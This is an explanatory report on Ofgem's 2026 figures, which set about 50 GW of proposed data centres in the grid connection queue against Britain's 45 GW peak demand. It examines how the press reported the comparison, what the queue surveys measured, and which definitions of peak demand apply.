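# Ofgem's 2026 figures on proposed data centres and Britain's peak electricity demand

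## What Ofgem said in February 2026

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Before one can open in Great Britain, its developer needs a contract to draw power from the electricity grid. The queue of projects that have such a contract but are still waiting to connect has grown very fast since late 2024. On 13 February 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator for England, Scotland and Wales, published a paper about that queue. *Demand Connections Reform* (2026) gives a combined capacity of 50 gigawatts (GW) for about 140 proposed data centres, and a national peak demand of 45 GW. Ofgem did not compare the two figures in the paper, and it is not obvious that they should be compared, but newspapers soon put them side by side, which made it seem that new data centres alone could draw more power than the whole country does now.

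The paper is a "call for input", which is less formal than a consultation, though several journalists called it one. Ofgem uses such calls to gather evidence and opinions, and explains on its page *Consultations* that the replies may help it draft a later consultation but are not part of the formal process. Ofgem said the paper contained its current thinking and no final decisions, and gave people four weeks to reply. In June it added a summary of the 120 respondents' views to the call's web page, *Demand connections reform* (2026).

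In guidance of 6 November 2025, *Our response to the recent surge in demand connection applications*, Ofgem had already warned that contracts to draw power had grown from 41 GW to 125 GW in seven months, exceeding even the most ambitious demand forecasts, and that weak projects could block better ones behind them. By February it had identified three problems. The queue was large and contained many projects that would probably never connect. Developers with well-advanced projects could not connect quickly enough, partly because of the weak projects and partly because new lines and power stations take years to build. And nobody had a way to move a nationally important project forward.

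### Who runs the grid, and what a place in the queue is worth

Ofgem licenses the companies that operate the grid and sets the rules they follow, as it explains in *What we regulate*. One licence holder is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body that balances supply and demand and handles applications to connect to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances. Separate companies, the transmission owners, own those lines, and distribution network operators run the lower-voltage regional networks that reach homes and most businesses. Ofgem's paper calls both groups "network companies". The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) is the ministry responsible for energy policy.

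The figures in the dispute are all in gigawatts, which measure the rate at which energy is used. A site that draws 1 GW for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. NESO's *Your Connections journey* explains that applicants give NESO the size of their project in megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt). The contract then sets the most power the site may draw at any moment, which can differ from what it draws on an ordinary day. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, NESO forecast 5.2 GW of data centres in 2030, using just over 20 terawatt-hours in the year (a terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours). Running at full capacity all year, those sites would use about 46 terawatt-hours, so the forecast implies that they will draw around 44% of their capacity on average.

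According to *Securing grid access*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, a developer applies to NESO for a connection at transmission voltages (275 kilovolts in England and Wales, 132 in Scotland) or to the local distribution operator for one at lower voltages. NESO's *Connections Offer Process* sets out the steps for applying to NESO. The developer attends a preliminary meeting, submits a form with technical data and pays a fee. NESO then has three months to make an offer, during which the transmission owner works out what it would have to build. The developer has another three months to sign, and after signing provides security, a financial guarantee against the cost of those works. Planning permission is not one of the steps, but in February Ofgem listed it among the requirements it might add for data centres.

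Until recently, the network companies connected projects in the order in which they had applied. Under a reform known as TMO4+, which Ofgem approved in April 2025, NESO instead checks each project against a set of criteria. Projects that pass get a "Gate 2" offer, with a confirmed connection date, a connection point and a position in the queue. According to NESO's *About Connections Reform*, the rest get a Gate 1 offer with no confirmed date, or can choose to leave. Power stations and batteries have to show that they are ready and that the country needs them, but projects that draw power have to show only that they are ready.

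Ofgem wrote that most of the 140 data centres were likely to receive a Gate 2 offer. This means that NESO would probably accept them as ready and give them a connection date, which may be a long way off. For a project that already has a contract, the offer varies that contract, with a new date, new works and new costs, according to National Grid's *NGED Gate 2 customer FAQs* (2026). The news service Wired-Gov, in *UK energy regulators advance grid connections reforms*, counted 99 GW of transmission-connected demand in the reformed pipeline. Only about 13 GW of this had priority for 2030, and most of the total fell into the category for 2035.

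### The two figures in the paper

The 45 GW figure appears first, in paragraph 2.5. Ofgem says there that the entire demand queue has grown to 125 GW and adds, "for comparison", that peak demand in Great Britain was 45 GW on Wednesday 11 February 2026, two days before publication. The 125 GW covers all projects waiting to draw power, not only data centres.

The 50 GW figure appears two paragraphs later, in 2.7, and comes from a different source, a NESO survey of projects in the queue. In its initial findings, NESO identified "around 140 (50 GW) data centres". Developers of 71 of them, totalling around 20 GW, said they had reached a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money to build. Ofgem repeats these numbers in paragraph 5.6 and does not mention peak demand in either place.

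Ofgem compared a queue of 125 GW with a peak of 45 GW, so the queue was nearly three times the peak. It did not make the smaller claim that data centres alone exceeded the peak by 5 GW.

Ofgem might have made the comparison elsewhere, perhaps in a statement to the press, but neither the November guidance nor the web page for the call contains a figure for peak demand. In their story of 24 February, *The Guardian*'s reporters attributed the 50 GW to the regulator's consultation, which suggests they used the published paper rather than a private briefing. A press officer could still have offered the comparison over the phone, but journalists more likely did the subtraction themselves, since the two numbers are only two paragraphs apart. In November, the German technology site Heise had similarly credited Ofgem, in *Data center boom*, with saying that 125 GW was more than double Britain's peak,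 though Ofgem's guidance of that month contains no such statement.

### How the story travelled

*The Times* reported the figures in February, and other outlets passed its story on. The trade publication Data Centre Review reported in *AI data centre growth could put UK net zero targets under fresh* (2026) that the 50 GW was higher than "Britain's recent peak electricity demand of 45GW" and about five times what the government had assumed in planning for a clean power grid by 2030, which would put that assumption near 10 GW. Global Government Forum kept a little more of the original in *Data centres threaten UK's ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs*, describing the 45 GW as the peak "on a recent day".

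Milmo and Ambrose (2026) wrote in *The Guardian*, in *New datacentres 'risk doubling national peak power demands'*, that the 50 GW was 5 GW more than "current average peak demand". An average peak would have to be calculated from many days, whereas Ofgem had given the peak for a single day. A week later the law firm CMS, in *Power Hungry* (2026), attributed the whole comparison to Ofgem's paper, but omitted the date and wrote that the data centres would exceed the country's "total peak demand". Some sources did keep the date. The engineering institution IET, in *AI data centre boom could push up UK electricity demand*, gave 11 February as the date of the 45 GW peak and compared that peak with the 125 GW queue, as Ofgem had.

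Global Government Forum and Workplace Insight, in *Rapid growth in number of proposed data centres raises huge concerns*, both made the opposite error by describing the 140 projects as connection "enquiries". NESO had aimed its survey at customers who already held agreements to connect to the transmission network. A signed contract backed by a guarantee is much firmer than an enquiry, even if the project never goes ahead.

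*The Guardian*'s print headline was about doubling peak demand. Adding the proposed data centres' 50 GW to the current peak of 45 GW gives 95 GW, but demand would reach that level only if developers built all 140 sites and every site drew its full contracted capacity just when everyone else's demand was highest. The newspaper's online headline was about doubling electricity use, meaning energy used over a year, which neither of Ofgem's figures measures. If the proposed data centres used the same average share of their capacity as those in NESO's 2030 forecast, they would draw an average of about 22 GW over the year. That would still be a very large addition, but it is less than half of 50 GW.

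On 23 February a member of the House of Lords asked the government about reports that, according to Ofgem, applications from data centres exceeded "even the most ambitious demand forecasts" and would put carbon budgets at risk. Ofgem had used the quoted words about applications from all kinds of demand projects. Its concern about emissions was that data centres might delay the connection of other projects that Britain needs to decarbonise, and its paper contains nothing about carbon budgets. Lord Whitehead (2026), in *Energy*, replied for DESNZ on 9 March and pointed to the reforms that the government was preparing with Ofgem and NESO.

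### What Ofgem did claim

Ofgem's argument was about the state of the queue, and in some ways it contradicts the headlines. Ofgem expected "a significant number" of the queued projects to be non-viable, meaning unlikely ever to connect, for example because the developer cannot get planning permission or finance. It complained that such projects were giving "materially inaccurate signals" about how much network the country has to build. Ofgem therefore cannot have been treating the queue as a forecast of demand.

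The paper's strongest wording is in paragraph 4.9, where Ofgem explains why it wants to deal with data centres before other kinds of demand. Ofgem wrote that initial evidence suggested data centres made up a large part of the queue, "far beyond forecast future need and what the system can reasonably support". Ofgem was comparing the requests with forecasts of what Britain will need and with what the grid can carry. Readers could easily confuse this with the newspapers' claim, which compared the requests with a day's peak demand in February.

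Ofgem took the 20 GW with a reported investment decision as a sign of "a significant volume of mature data centre projects", and did not dismiss the queue as mostly speculative. It also conceded that Britain connects good projects too slowly. The paper outlines a three-part reform shaped by concerns about both speculative projects and slow connections.

- **Curate**, which Ofgem leads, is meant to clear out non-viable projects and keep new ones from joining. Ofgem floated a refundable deposit, a fee that rises over time and falls due if a project stalls, and a charge that developers would never get back, along with stricter tests of readiness.
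- **Plan**, which the government leads, would let ministers reserve grid capacity for strategic projects or reallocate it to them, possibly by auction. DESNZ took this up in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, with a proposal to bring data centre connections into line with what the energy system can provide.
- **Connect**, which Ofgem, the government and NESO share, is about speed. Developers could build more of their own high-voltage equipment, or accept a connection that starts small and grows, or one that the operator can restrict at times.

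The order was to be "Curate now, Plan next". Ofgem added that if the first and third parts worked well, the government might not need to be as strict in the second. It also proposed applying the new rules to projects already in the queue, so a developer with a signed agreement might have to meet new conditions to keep it.

### What the comparison leaves open

Whether 50 GW is more than Britain's peak demand depends first on how the data centres were counted. The figure came from a survey with 229 responses. Five months later, in a July 2026 press release, Ofgem referred to around 73 GW of data centres in the queue, an increase of almost half. The increase may reflect new projects or only a fuller list, so it matters who was counted each time.

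The figure for peak demand is also unsettled. *UK Grid Overwhelmed by Data-Center Requests for Connections* (Bloomberg Law, November 2025) reported that National Grid hoped to connect up to 19 GW of new facilities in five years, which it put at about a third of current peak demand. That implies a peak of about 57 GW, well above the 45 GW figure of 11 February. Demand from the 140 proposed data centres would be 7 GW below this higher peak.

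The biggest uncertainty is how much of the 50 GW developers will build, and by when. Readers of the same paper have chosen different figures. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* used only the 20 GW that had a reported investment decision. Ofgem expected many projects in the queue to fail but did not estimate how many gigawatts they would account for.

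## Surveys and records of the connection queue

Industry rules require NESO to keep a register of power stations with contracts to connect to the transmission network, but not of customers who will draw power from it, and NESO keeps no register of those customers. When someone asked in February 2026 for a list of the sites that take power directly from the transmission network, NESO (2026) refused on 18 March, saying that it would have to search several sets of records by hand and that the staff who could do this were busy with connections reform. It added that about 20 GW in its queue data was labelled as transmission-connected demand, and that this total might change substantially once it had finished sorting projects into categories. NESO's *Unveiling the new project pipeline to deliver Clean Power by 2030*, an announcement from December 2025, had put the same kind of demand at 99 GW.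 Projects totalling 79 GW are very unlikely to have left the queue in three months, so most of the difference probably comes from how projects were labelled.

Data centres are even harder to find in these records. In reply to another request five days later, NESO (2026) said that it logs applications to change a connection contract only as "Demand" or "Generation & Demand". Details of what the customer plans to build are likely to be in technical appendices. To find out how many battery projects had turned into data centres, staff would have had to read more than 300 applications, which NESO thought would take over 150 hours.

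Ofgem and NESO have had to count the data centres by asking developers and network companies about them. Their totals have changed because they have asked different groups at different times.

### Contracts signed by mid-2025

The oldest figures come from the Energy Networks Association, the trade body for the network companies, and cover every kind of demand. In November 2024 developers had contracts for 41 GW, of which 17 GW was on the transmission network and 24 GW on the regional distribution networks. By June 2025 Ofgem gives the total as 125 GW, with 97 GW on the transmission network and 29 GW on the distribution networks (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Almost all the growth was on the transmission network, where contracted demand rose nearly sixfold, while on the distribution networks it rose by about a fifth.

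The network companies compile these data every month. In *Facilitating Decarbonisation and Resilience*, a presentation for the association, Boyer (2024) noted that they do so on a "reasonable endeavours basis", without the checks that apply to formal regulatory submissions. Boyer put contracted demand at 43 GW in September 2024, 2 GW more than the November figure. Some projects may have left the queue in between, or the data may be imprecise by that much. Either way, the difference is small compared with the rise of 84 GW.

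A project enters the contracted total when its developer accepts an offer, which can be months after applying. In June 2025, contracted demand rose by about 19 GW, nearly a quarter of the increase since November. Energy Networks Association's *Connections Delivery Board* (2026), a set of slides for a meeting with Ofgem and the government, attributed part of that month's growth in the queue to applications that developers had made before a pause at transmission level. The data therefore show when developers accepted offers, and some of the rush to apply must have come earlier.

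The "June" data also cover the first days of July, as the association stopped collecting on 8 July 2025, when NESO opened a portal where developers could submit evidence under the new connection rules. According to Energy Networks Association's *Ofgem Connections Delivery Board January 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), it had no later data six months on. The transmission queue had paused while NESO reordered it, but distribution operators were still seeing interest from new customers. The 125 GW figure was therefore seven months old when Ofgem compared it with a day's peak demand in February 2026, and more than a year old when Ofgem used it again in July.

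The association's totals also did not show how much of the demand came from data centres. In November 2025 Ofgem could say only that it understood data centres to account for "a significant share" of the growth. NESO began its survey the same day to find out more.

### NESO's voluntary survey

NESO sent the survey to customers who already had agreements to draw power from the transmission network, and to developers of power stations whose agreements included some demand. It did not survey projects on the distribution networks. NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026) reports 243 responses. NESO could not match 14 of these to its records, leaving 229 that it could analyse fully. The summary also reports that about 16 GW of the capacity in the survey lacked enough data to match. If those 14 responses account for that capacity, they average more than 1 GW each, and some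 of the largest projects in the survey were the hardest to verify.

Data centres accounted for 50,802 MW in 152 "project phases". A project that plans to connect in stages can have several phases, which probably explains why Ofgem wrote of "around 140" data centres. The responses totalled about 93 GW, and data centres made up 55% of this. The total includes 21 GW for batteries and other energy storage, which NESO treats as separate from the demand queue. Without storage, the total is 72 GW and the data centres' share is 71%.

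Comparing that 72 GW with the 97 GW of transmission contracts in the association's data suggests that customers with roughly a quarter of the capacity did not reply, although the two sets of records define demand slightly differently. NESO's summary does not give the number of customers contacted, but it describes the responses as "heavily weighted towards Gate 2", meaning projects that had passed the readiness tests. Developers who had lost interest in a site had little reason to fill in a voluntary form, so the survey probably makes the queue look healthier than it is.

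NESO asked developers whether each project had a financial commitment, with evidence of a final investment decision. Developers reported such a decision for 71 data centres, totalling 21.6 GW, and answered no for another 77, totalling 29.6 GW. The projects with a reported decision were smaller, averaging about 304 MW against 384 MW for those whose developers answered no.

Other answers in the survey cast doubt on the 71 reported investment decisions. Only 32% of the data centres had secured an off-taker, a customer who has agreed to use the site's computing capacity. If that percentage applies to the same 148 projects, about 47 of them had a customer, so at least 24 developers reported an investment decision without one. Some companies build first and look for tenants later, but many data centre developers in the survey said that their customers were waiting for a firm connection date. Most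 projects in the survey, counting all types, also lacked planning permission, and a company would not normally commit the full cost of a data centre before it had permission to build it. Some respondents may have meant something weaker, such as a budget for the early stages.

Developers also had a reason to sound confident, because NESO launched the survey the day Ofgem announced its plans to deal with weak projects in the queue, and they could reasonably guess that their answers would influence the new rules. NESO warned that the results were "indicative only" and reflected developers' intentions, which it had not yet checked against other data. NESO wrote that a significant majority of all projects had reached financial commitment, but the table on the same page shows 94 answering yes and 149 answering no.

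The survey gives a reasonable minimum for how much capacity developers of transmission-connected data centres were still willing to confirm in late 2025, apart from the responses that NESO could not match. It cannot show what share of the whole queue has funding. Applying the 71 projects' share of the survey to a later, larger total would assume that developers who did not reply were as advanced as those who did.

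### The mandatory request and the July count

In March 2026 NESO used its legal powers to collect the information again. Its *Demand Information Request Notice (IRN)* went to the same kinds of customer as the survey, but this time they had to give complete and accurate answers by 13 April. NESO asked for more detail on how ready each project was and what might delay it, and required a separate form for every project. It promised to keep the answers confidential and not to use them against any individual project, which should have made developers a little less inclined to exaggerate.

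A mandatory request largely removes the problem of customers choosing not to answer, but NESO still had to know whom to ask. It told customers who believed they should have received the request to get in touch if they had not heard from it by 13 March. This was a sensible precaution for an organisation without a register of demand connections, and it shows that NESO could not be sure its mailing list was complete.

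The distribution operators asked their own customers similar questions in the same month, and NESO combined the answers. Replying was voluntary, so non-response remained a problem for the distribution networks. Records of projects on these networks were already weaker. NESO had left them out when it retested the existing queue, according to the association's slides, and in November Ofgem had asked the operators to collect better evidence of how far their applicants' projects had progressed.

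Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), its consultation of 29 July, combines both sets of answers with the earlier survey, queue totals from NESO and the Energy Networks Association, and Companies House records. It identifies around 73 GW of data centres in about 315 projects, ranging from 1 MW to 1,500 MW. Ofgem's breakdown by size is below, with each band's average calculated from its totals.

| Size of project | Projects | Total capacity (MW) | Share of capacity | Average project (MW) |
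|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 10 MW | 11 | 76 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10–50 MW | 47 | 1,370 | 1.9% | 29 |
| 50–100 MW | 51 | 3,492 | 4.8% | 68 |
| 100–500 MW | 166 | 36,632 | 50.2% | 221 |
| 500 MW and over | 40 | 31,408 | 43.0% | 785 |
| All | 315 | 72,978 | 100% | 232 |

The 206 projects of 100 MW or more make up about two thirds of all projects and 93% of the capacity. The other 109 total less than 5 GW, about as much as six average projects from the top band. Even if the distribution operators missed dozens of small data centres, counting them would barely change the total capacity, although it would change the number of projects.

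The 40 largest sites account for 43% of the capacity. Without them, the data centre queue would be about 42 GW, which is below the 45 GW peak that Ofgem quotes. Whether the queue exceeds that peak can therefore depend on whether these 40 proposals are serious. They also raise the average to 232 MW, so it does not describe a typical project very well.

The July data are better than the survey at showing which contracts exist, but they do not show how many separate data centres developers want to build. IET's *Data centres face hefty fees to secure connections* gives the hypothetical example of a developer who wants one 500 MW data centre but applies for connections in five places, expecting to be refused planning permission in many of them. If all five applications led to contracts, they would add 2,500 MW to the queue for one data centre. Ofgem also describes developers who hold several projects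 in case one fails or is delayed. Company records can help to show that two sites have the same owner, but they are less useful for working out whether that owner means to build on both.

### The December 2026 analysis

Ofgem published a further analysis of the queue on 7 December 2026, and its director general for infrastructure highlighted it that evening in evidence to a parliamentary committee. *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026), a press release from the campaign group Foxglove, quotes the analysis's main finding that the "identified" data centre queue had reached 75.8 GW across 373 projects, of which 8.2 GW was due to connect by 2030.

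The word "identified" is a useful qualification because NESO's records distinguish poorly between data centres and other demand. The identified queue may grow because developers have signed new contracts, or because Ofgem has recognised that more of the existing contracts are for data centres.

Compared with July, the queue had gained 58 projects but only about 2.8 GW, an average of just under 50 MW for each extra project. The average size across the whole queue fell from 232 MW to about 203 MW. The simplest explanation is that most of the additions were small, although these are net changes, so a few large projects may have left while others joined. Small additions would be expected if Ofgem was getting better information about the distribution networks or if new demand was arriving mainly there. Campbell quotes the totals without the method behind them, so it is hard to tell which.

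### Why the totals do not show steady growth

The recorded queue grew by almost half in the first half of 2026, from 50 GW to 73 GW, and then more slowly to 75.8 GW. Much of the first increase probably came from better coverage.

A rough calculation shows how large that effect could be. Excluding storage, data centres made up 71% of the survey's total. If they made up the same share of the 99 GW of transmission-connected demand that NESO announced in December 2025, they would have accounted for about 70 GW on the transmission network alone. That is close to the July total, without any new projects. The assumption is crude, because the customers who did not reply may have included fewer data centres, but non-response and the missing distribution projects are together easily large enough to explain the difference.

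Project sizes also fit this explanation. The roughly 140 data centres in the survey averaged about 360 MW. The July list has some 175 more projects and 22 GW more capacity, so the additional projects average less than 130 MW. Smaller projects are more likely to connect to the lower-voltage distribution networks, which the survey did not cover.

New projects also had limited opportunity to join at transmission level. That part of the queue had paused by January 2026, and NESO sent its mandatory request in March. Existing projects could still change during the reforms, and Ofgem found that at least 9 GW of transmission projects had switched from batteries to data centres by August 2025. But those switches came before NESO began its survey in November, so they would not explain an increase after that date.

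Some of the growth may be real. In July Ofgem wrote that the number of data centre applications and the capacity they sought were increasing, and the distribution operators had reported continued interest in January. But the published totals cannot show how fast the queue is growing, because Ofgem would need to count the same groups of customers in the same way at regular intervals. Ofgem told respondents in July that it was working with NESO and the network companies to collect data more regularly.

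Combining figures from different dates causes a separate error. The summary at the start of the July consultation gives the rise from 41 GW to 125 GW and then adds: "Of this, around 73 GW are data centres." The IET repeated the two figures together. Dividing 73 GW by 125 GW gives a data centre share of 58%, but the 125 GW is for early July 2025, while much of the evidence for the 73 GW dates from March 2026 or later. In between, NESO reordered the transmission queue and the distribution operators kept taking requests. Nobody has published a total for all demand that was collected together with the 73 GW, so the true share for 2026 is unknown. Both figures behind the 71% from NESO's survey come from the same exercise, but that percentage applies only to the transmission-level customers who replied.

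In July, Bambridge (2026) reported in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers* that data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of the 125 GW. The figure came from Ofgem's press release of 29 July, which opens by describing the rise from 41 GW to 125 GW as "driven largely by data centre projects, accounting for at least 80GWs". It is unclear whether the 80 GW refers to the rise or to the whole queue. The release later gives the consultation's lower figure of around 73 GW.

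Ofgem did not explain the difference between the 80 GW and 73 GW figures. Contracted demand of all kinds on the transmission network rose by 80 GW over the period, from 17 GW to 97 GW, so someone may have counted that entire increase as data centres. The 73 GW figure is the better one for July because it comes with a list of sources and a table of project sizes, while the 80 GW figure has no published breakdown.

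## Metered records of peak demand

Ofgem has twice given Britain's peak demand as 45 GW, but the two figures are for different days and probably measure different things. In February, Ofgem gave the figure for a single day, 11 February 2026, and linked to a page run by Elexon, the company that settles payments in the electricity market. In July, it gave 45 GW as the peak for 2025/26 and cited NESO's Triad data, a record of the busiest half-hours of the winter. Government statistics give a higher peak of 51.5 GW. The 50 GW of data centres in the February paper is therefore above Ofgem's figure for peak demand but below the government's.

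### Two different peaks of 45 GW

The July figure can be traced to NESO's *Triads 2025/26* (2026), which lists the half-hour of highest demand for every day from November to February. The highest entry is 45,004 MW, in the half-hour ending at 17:30 on Monday 5 January 2026. Ofgem's summary mistakenly places this peak "in 2025". The highest figure for 2025 on the same measure was almost certainly the 44.2 GW of 9 January, given in *Triads up; AAHEDC down; solar sets record* (2025), a customer update from the electricity supplier Drax.

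The February figure is harder to explain. NESO's list gives a peak of only 38.7 GW for 11 February, lower than the peaks on more than 30 other days that winter. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026), a set of slides for an industry meeting a week later, gives 40.2 GW for the same evening. Adding the 2.1 GW that NESO estimated for wind farms on the regional networks brings this to 42.3 GW, still well short of 45 GW.

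Ofgem's 45 GW figure most likely came from a broader series than the one in the slides. NESO's *Historic Demand Data 2025* defines two series that also appear on Elexon's site. The slides use National Demand, which is the output of metered power stations minus the electricity used to run the stations, pump water uphill at hydro storage plants, and supply exports. Transmission System Demand includes all three. NESO assumes that the stations use 0.6 GW in winter, so exports and pumping would have had to add about 4.2 GW to bring the total to 45 GW. This is quite possible, as the cables to neighbouring countries can carry about 10 GW. But Ofgem did not name the series, and the page it linked to is for demand forecasts, so the figure may have been a forecast. If it did come from the broader series, several gigawatts of the "peak electricity demand in GB" may have been exports.

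### Small generators and the transmission meters

None of these series measures all the electricity used in Britain. NESO's meters are on the transmission network, but many wind farms, solar panels and small gas engines connect to the regional networks instead. If a town is using 100 MW and a wind farm on its regional network is producing 30 MW, the transmission network delivers only 70 MW, which is the amount counted in the national figure. When the wind drops, the town's recorded demand rises even though it is using no more electricity than before.

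NESO describes these wind and solar farms as "invisible" to it and estimates their output with a model. Their output varies a lot with the weather and the time of day. Solar panels on the regional networks reached 10.4 GW on 14 February 2026, according to NESO, but they produce nothing on a dark January evening, when national demand is usually highest. NESO also publishes a proxy for total customer demand that adds the estimated wind and solar output back in. The proxy still leaves out other small generators, such as gas engines, because NESO has no live data for them.

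Some customers try to lower the Triad figures, which complicates them further. NESO's *What are electricity Triads?* (2025) defines the Triads as the three half-hours of highest demand between November and February, separated by at least ten clear days. The gap prevents one cold spell from supplying all three. In 2025/26, demand was above 43 GW on 6 and 7 January, but both days were too close to the 5 January peak to count, and the next Triad was 41.2 GW on 3 February.

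NESO uses the three half-hours to charge large customers for the transmission network. It multiplies a regional tariff by the customer's average demand across them, so a factory that uses no electricity in any of the three avoids that part of its bill for the whole year. NESO identifies the Triads only after the winter, so customers have a reason to cut back on any evening that looks likely to contain one, and some pay consultants to predict them. The recorded peak therefore measures demand after these cuts.

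NESO's *Winter Review and Consultation 2025/26* (2026) gives the peak of 5 January as 47.3 GW of National Demand, 2.3 GW above the Triad figure for the same evening. NESO does not explain the difference in either document. Line losses may account for some of it, because National Demand is the total generated by power stations, including electricity lost in the lines, while the Triads come from the metering data used to bill customers.

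### The government's 51.5 GW

The Digest of UK Energy Statistics is the government's main annual collection of energy data. Its electricity chapter, DESNZ's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 5* (2026), reports that winter peak demand was 51.5 GW, up 8.8% on the equivalent figure for 2024, which was therefore about 47.3 GW. National Demand on 5 January 2026 matches that earlier figure only by coincidence.

Some of the gap between 45 and 51.5 GW arises because the figures cover different areas. The Digest covers the whole UK, whereas Ofgem's figures and the connection queue cover only Great Britain. Northern Ireland has a separate grid. Statista's *Simultaneous maximum load met by the major power producers*, which reproduces government data, gives 2022 peaks of 47.1 GW in Great Britain and 1.46 GW in Northern Ireland. Subtracting a similar amount from 51.5 GW leaves about 50 GW for Great Britain. On that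 basis, the data centre figure in the February paper and the national peak are practically equal, and which is larger depends on rounding.

About 2.7 GW still separates this from the National Demand peak of 47.3 GW. Exports may explain much of the gap. The title of the government series refers to the load that major power producers meet, which could include power for customers abroad. NESO reports that strong winds on 5 January allowed Britain to export during the evening peak. The government's peak also rose by 8.8%, while the highest Triad rose by less than 2% from one winter to the next, so British customers are unlikely to account for the larger rise. This explanation is an inference, because the chapter does not define its measure.

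It is also unclear which winter the figure describes. DESNZ presents it among the results for 2025, but a calendar year contains parts of two winters. Statista's *Plant load factor (PLF) of combined cycle gas turbine stations*, which covers how heavily gas power stations run, notes that the government's data for each year cover the 12 months to the following March. If the peak follows the same convention, the "2025" figure could come from the same cold evening in January 2026 as Ofgem's July figure. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from a different statistic, but the January date would fit with the exports.

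### The fall in peak demand since 2011

Britain's recorded peak used to be much higher. NESO's *Daily peak transmission system demand for the 2011/12 triad period* lists 52.5 GW for 15 December 2011, and demand exceeded 51 GW on most working days in the middle two weeks of that month. By the winter of 2017/18, all three Triads were below 50 GW, according to the trade magazine The Energyst. The January 2026 peak of 45.0 GW was about 14% below the 15 December 2011 figure.

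Electricity use has fallen. DESNZ attributes part of the fall to more efficient lighting and appliances and to the decline of traditional manufacturing, and industrial consumption in 2025 was the lowest since 1983. But some of the fall in the transmission peak comes from the growth of small generators. Companies other than the major power producers, including firms that generate for their own use, supplied about a fifth of UK generation in 2025, and their output grew by 7.2% that year.

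It is hard to tell from two winters whether the peak has begun to rise again. Drax reported that the average of the three Triads rose in 2024/25 for the first time in four years, to 42.75 GW. In 2025/26 the highest Triad rose again, but the average fell to 42.4 GW. The National Demand peak of 47.3 GW, on 5 January, was the highest since March 2018, largely because of the cold. NESO estimates that in normal weather for the time of year, the winter's peak would have been 44.2 GW, on 9 January. The weather must therefore have added at least 3 GW to demand on 5 January.

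### The queue as a share of each peak

NESO uses another kind of peak when it checks whether Britain will have enough power. Its *Winter Outlook 2026/27 Early View* (2026) defines the "average cold spell" peak as the highest demand in typical cold winter weather, including demand met by small regional generators. NESO simulates 30,000 winters, finds the peak in each, and takes the median, so a given winter has about an even chance of exceeding it. The latest outlook, *Winter Watch* (2026), puts spare supply for 2026/27 at 5.9 GW, or around 9.5% of peak demand, which implies a peak of about 62 GW.

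The table sets the three published totals for data centres in the queue against four of these peaks.

| Measure of peak demand | Peak (GW) | 50 GW (February 2026) | 73 GW (July 2026) | 75.8 GW (December 2026) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ofgem's figure; highest Triad of 2025/26 | 45 | 111% | 162% | 168% |
| Highest National Demand, 5 January 2026 | 47.3 | 106% | 154% | 160% |
| UK winter peak in the government's Digest | 51.5 | 97% | 142% | 147% |
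| NESO's cold-spell peak for 2026/27 (implied) | about 62 | 81% | 118% | 122% |

The February paper's claim holds for the two measures from the transmission meters but not for the other two. The cold-spell peak is the best guide to how much power British customers need in a cold winter, because it does not count local wind generation as a fall in demand. The data centres in the February paper came to about four fifths of that peak. However, the cold-spell peak is a forecast for a later winter rather than a metered record.

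The July and December totals exceed every measure in the table. Campbell, for the campaign group Foxglove, chose the government's 51.5 GW for the December comparison and rounded 147% up to 150%. Ofgem's own 45 GW would have given 168%, so the group made the more cautious comparison.

### Adding new load to the existing peak

It makes no particular difference to a power system when the queue passes 100% of peak demand, because new data centres would add to what Britain already uses. Existing data centres account for only a small part of the recorded peak. DESNZ estimates that they took 4.5 terawatt-hours from the grid in Great Britain in 2024, up from 1.3 in 2020. That averages about 0.5 GW over the year, or roughly 1% of the 45 GW peak.

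The two figures in each ratio are also different kinds of total. The queue adds up each site's maximum demand, whenever that occurs, while peak demand is what all customers draw in the same half-hour. A factory that uses 20 MW in the morning and 5 MW at 17:30 would count as 20 MW in a queue but add only 5 MW to a winter evening peak. The individual maximums of Britain's existing customers would add up to far more than 45 GW. Engineers use the term "coincidence of the peaks" for the share of those maximums that falls at the same moment.

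Data centres run day and night, so their peaks should coincide more than those of customers who switch off in the evening. However, they do not all draw their contracted maximum at the same time, and many never reach it.

For security of supply, it is more useful to compare the data centres' demand with spare supply than with total peak demand. The winter outlook gives a "de-rated margin" of 5.9 GW, which is the supply left over after NESO has allowed for peak demand, a reserve, and the likelihood that some plants will be unavailable. If supply did not grow, 12% of the 50 GW queue would use up this margin. However, developers will not connect 50 GW this winter, and new power stations and batteries will open in the meantime.

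The margin has been fairly stable. In NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025/26* (2025) it was 6.1 GW, or 10.0% of the cold-spell peak. In June NESO estimated a margin of 5.5 GW for 2026/27. It has since raised this to 5.9 GW, which it attributes to a better method of assessment rather than a change in the outlook. NESO expects higher peak demand this winter, largely balanced by new batteries, wind farms and gas plants. In June it estimated the risk of a shortfall at less than 0.1 hours a year, against a government limit of three hours.

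Subtracting peak demand from total generating capacity can overstate how much spare supply Britain has. DESNZ puts UK capacity at 74.5 GW after adjusting for the weather, 23 GW above its own figure for peak demand. But that total includes 14.1 GW for wind farms, based on their contribution over a range of conditions. NESO focuses on the hours when the system is under most stress, and in a worked example it counts 28 GW of installed wind as only 3.9 GW of dependable supply. Britain has also closed its coal power stations since the higher peak of 2011, so that peak does not prove that the system has room to spare.

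Spare supply is not always lowest on the days with the highest demand. On 5 January 2026 Britain had enough wind to export power at the peak, and NESO issued no warnings of tight supply all winter. NESO found that spare supply fell below its forecast range on 14 days. Ten of these were in March, after the coldest weather had passed, when fewer conventional power stations were available than NESO had expected. A data centre that runs all year would also draw power on those days.

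## Forecasts and scenarios of what will be built

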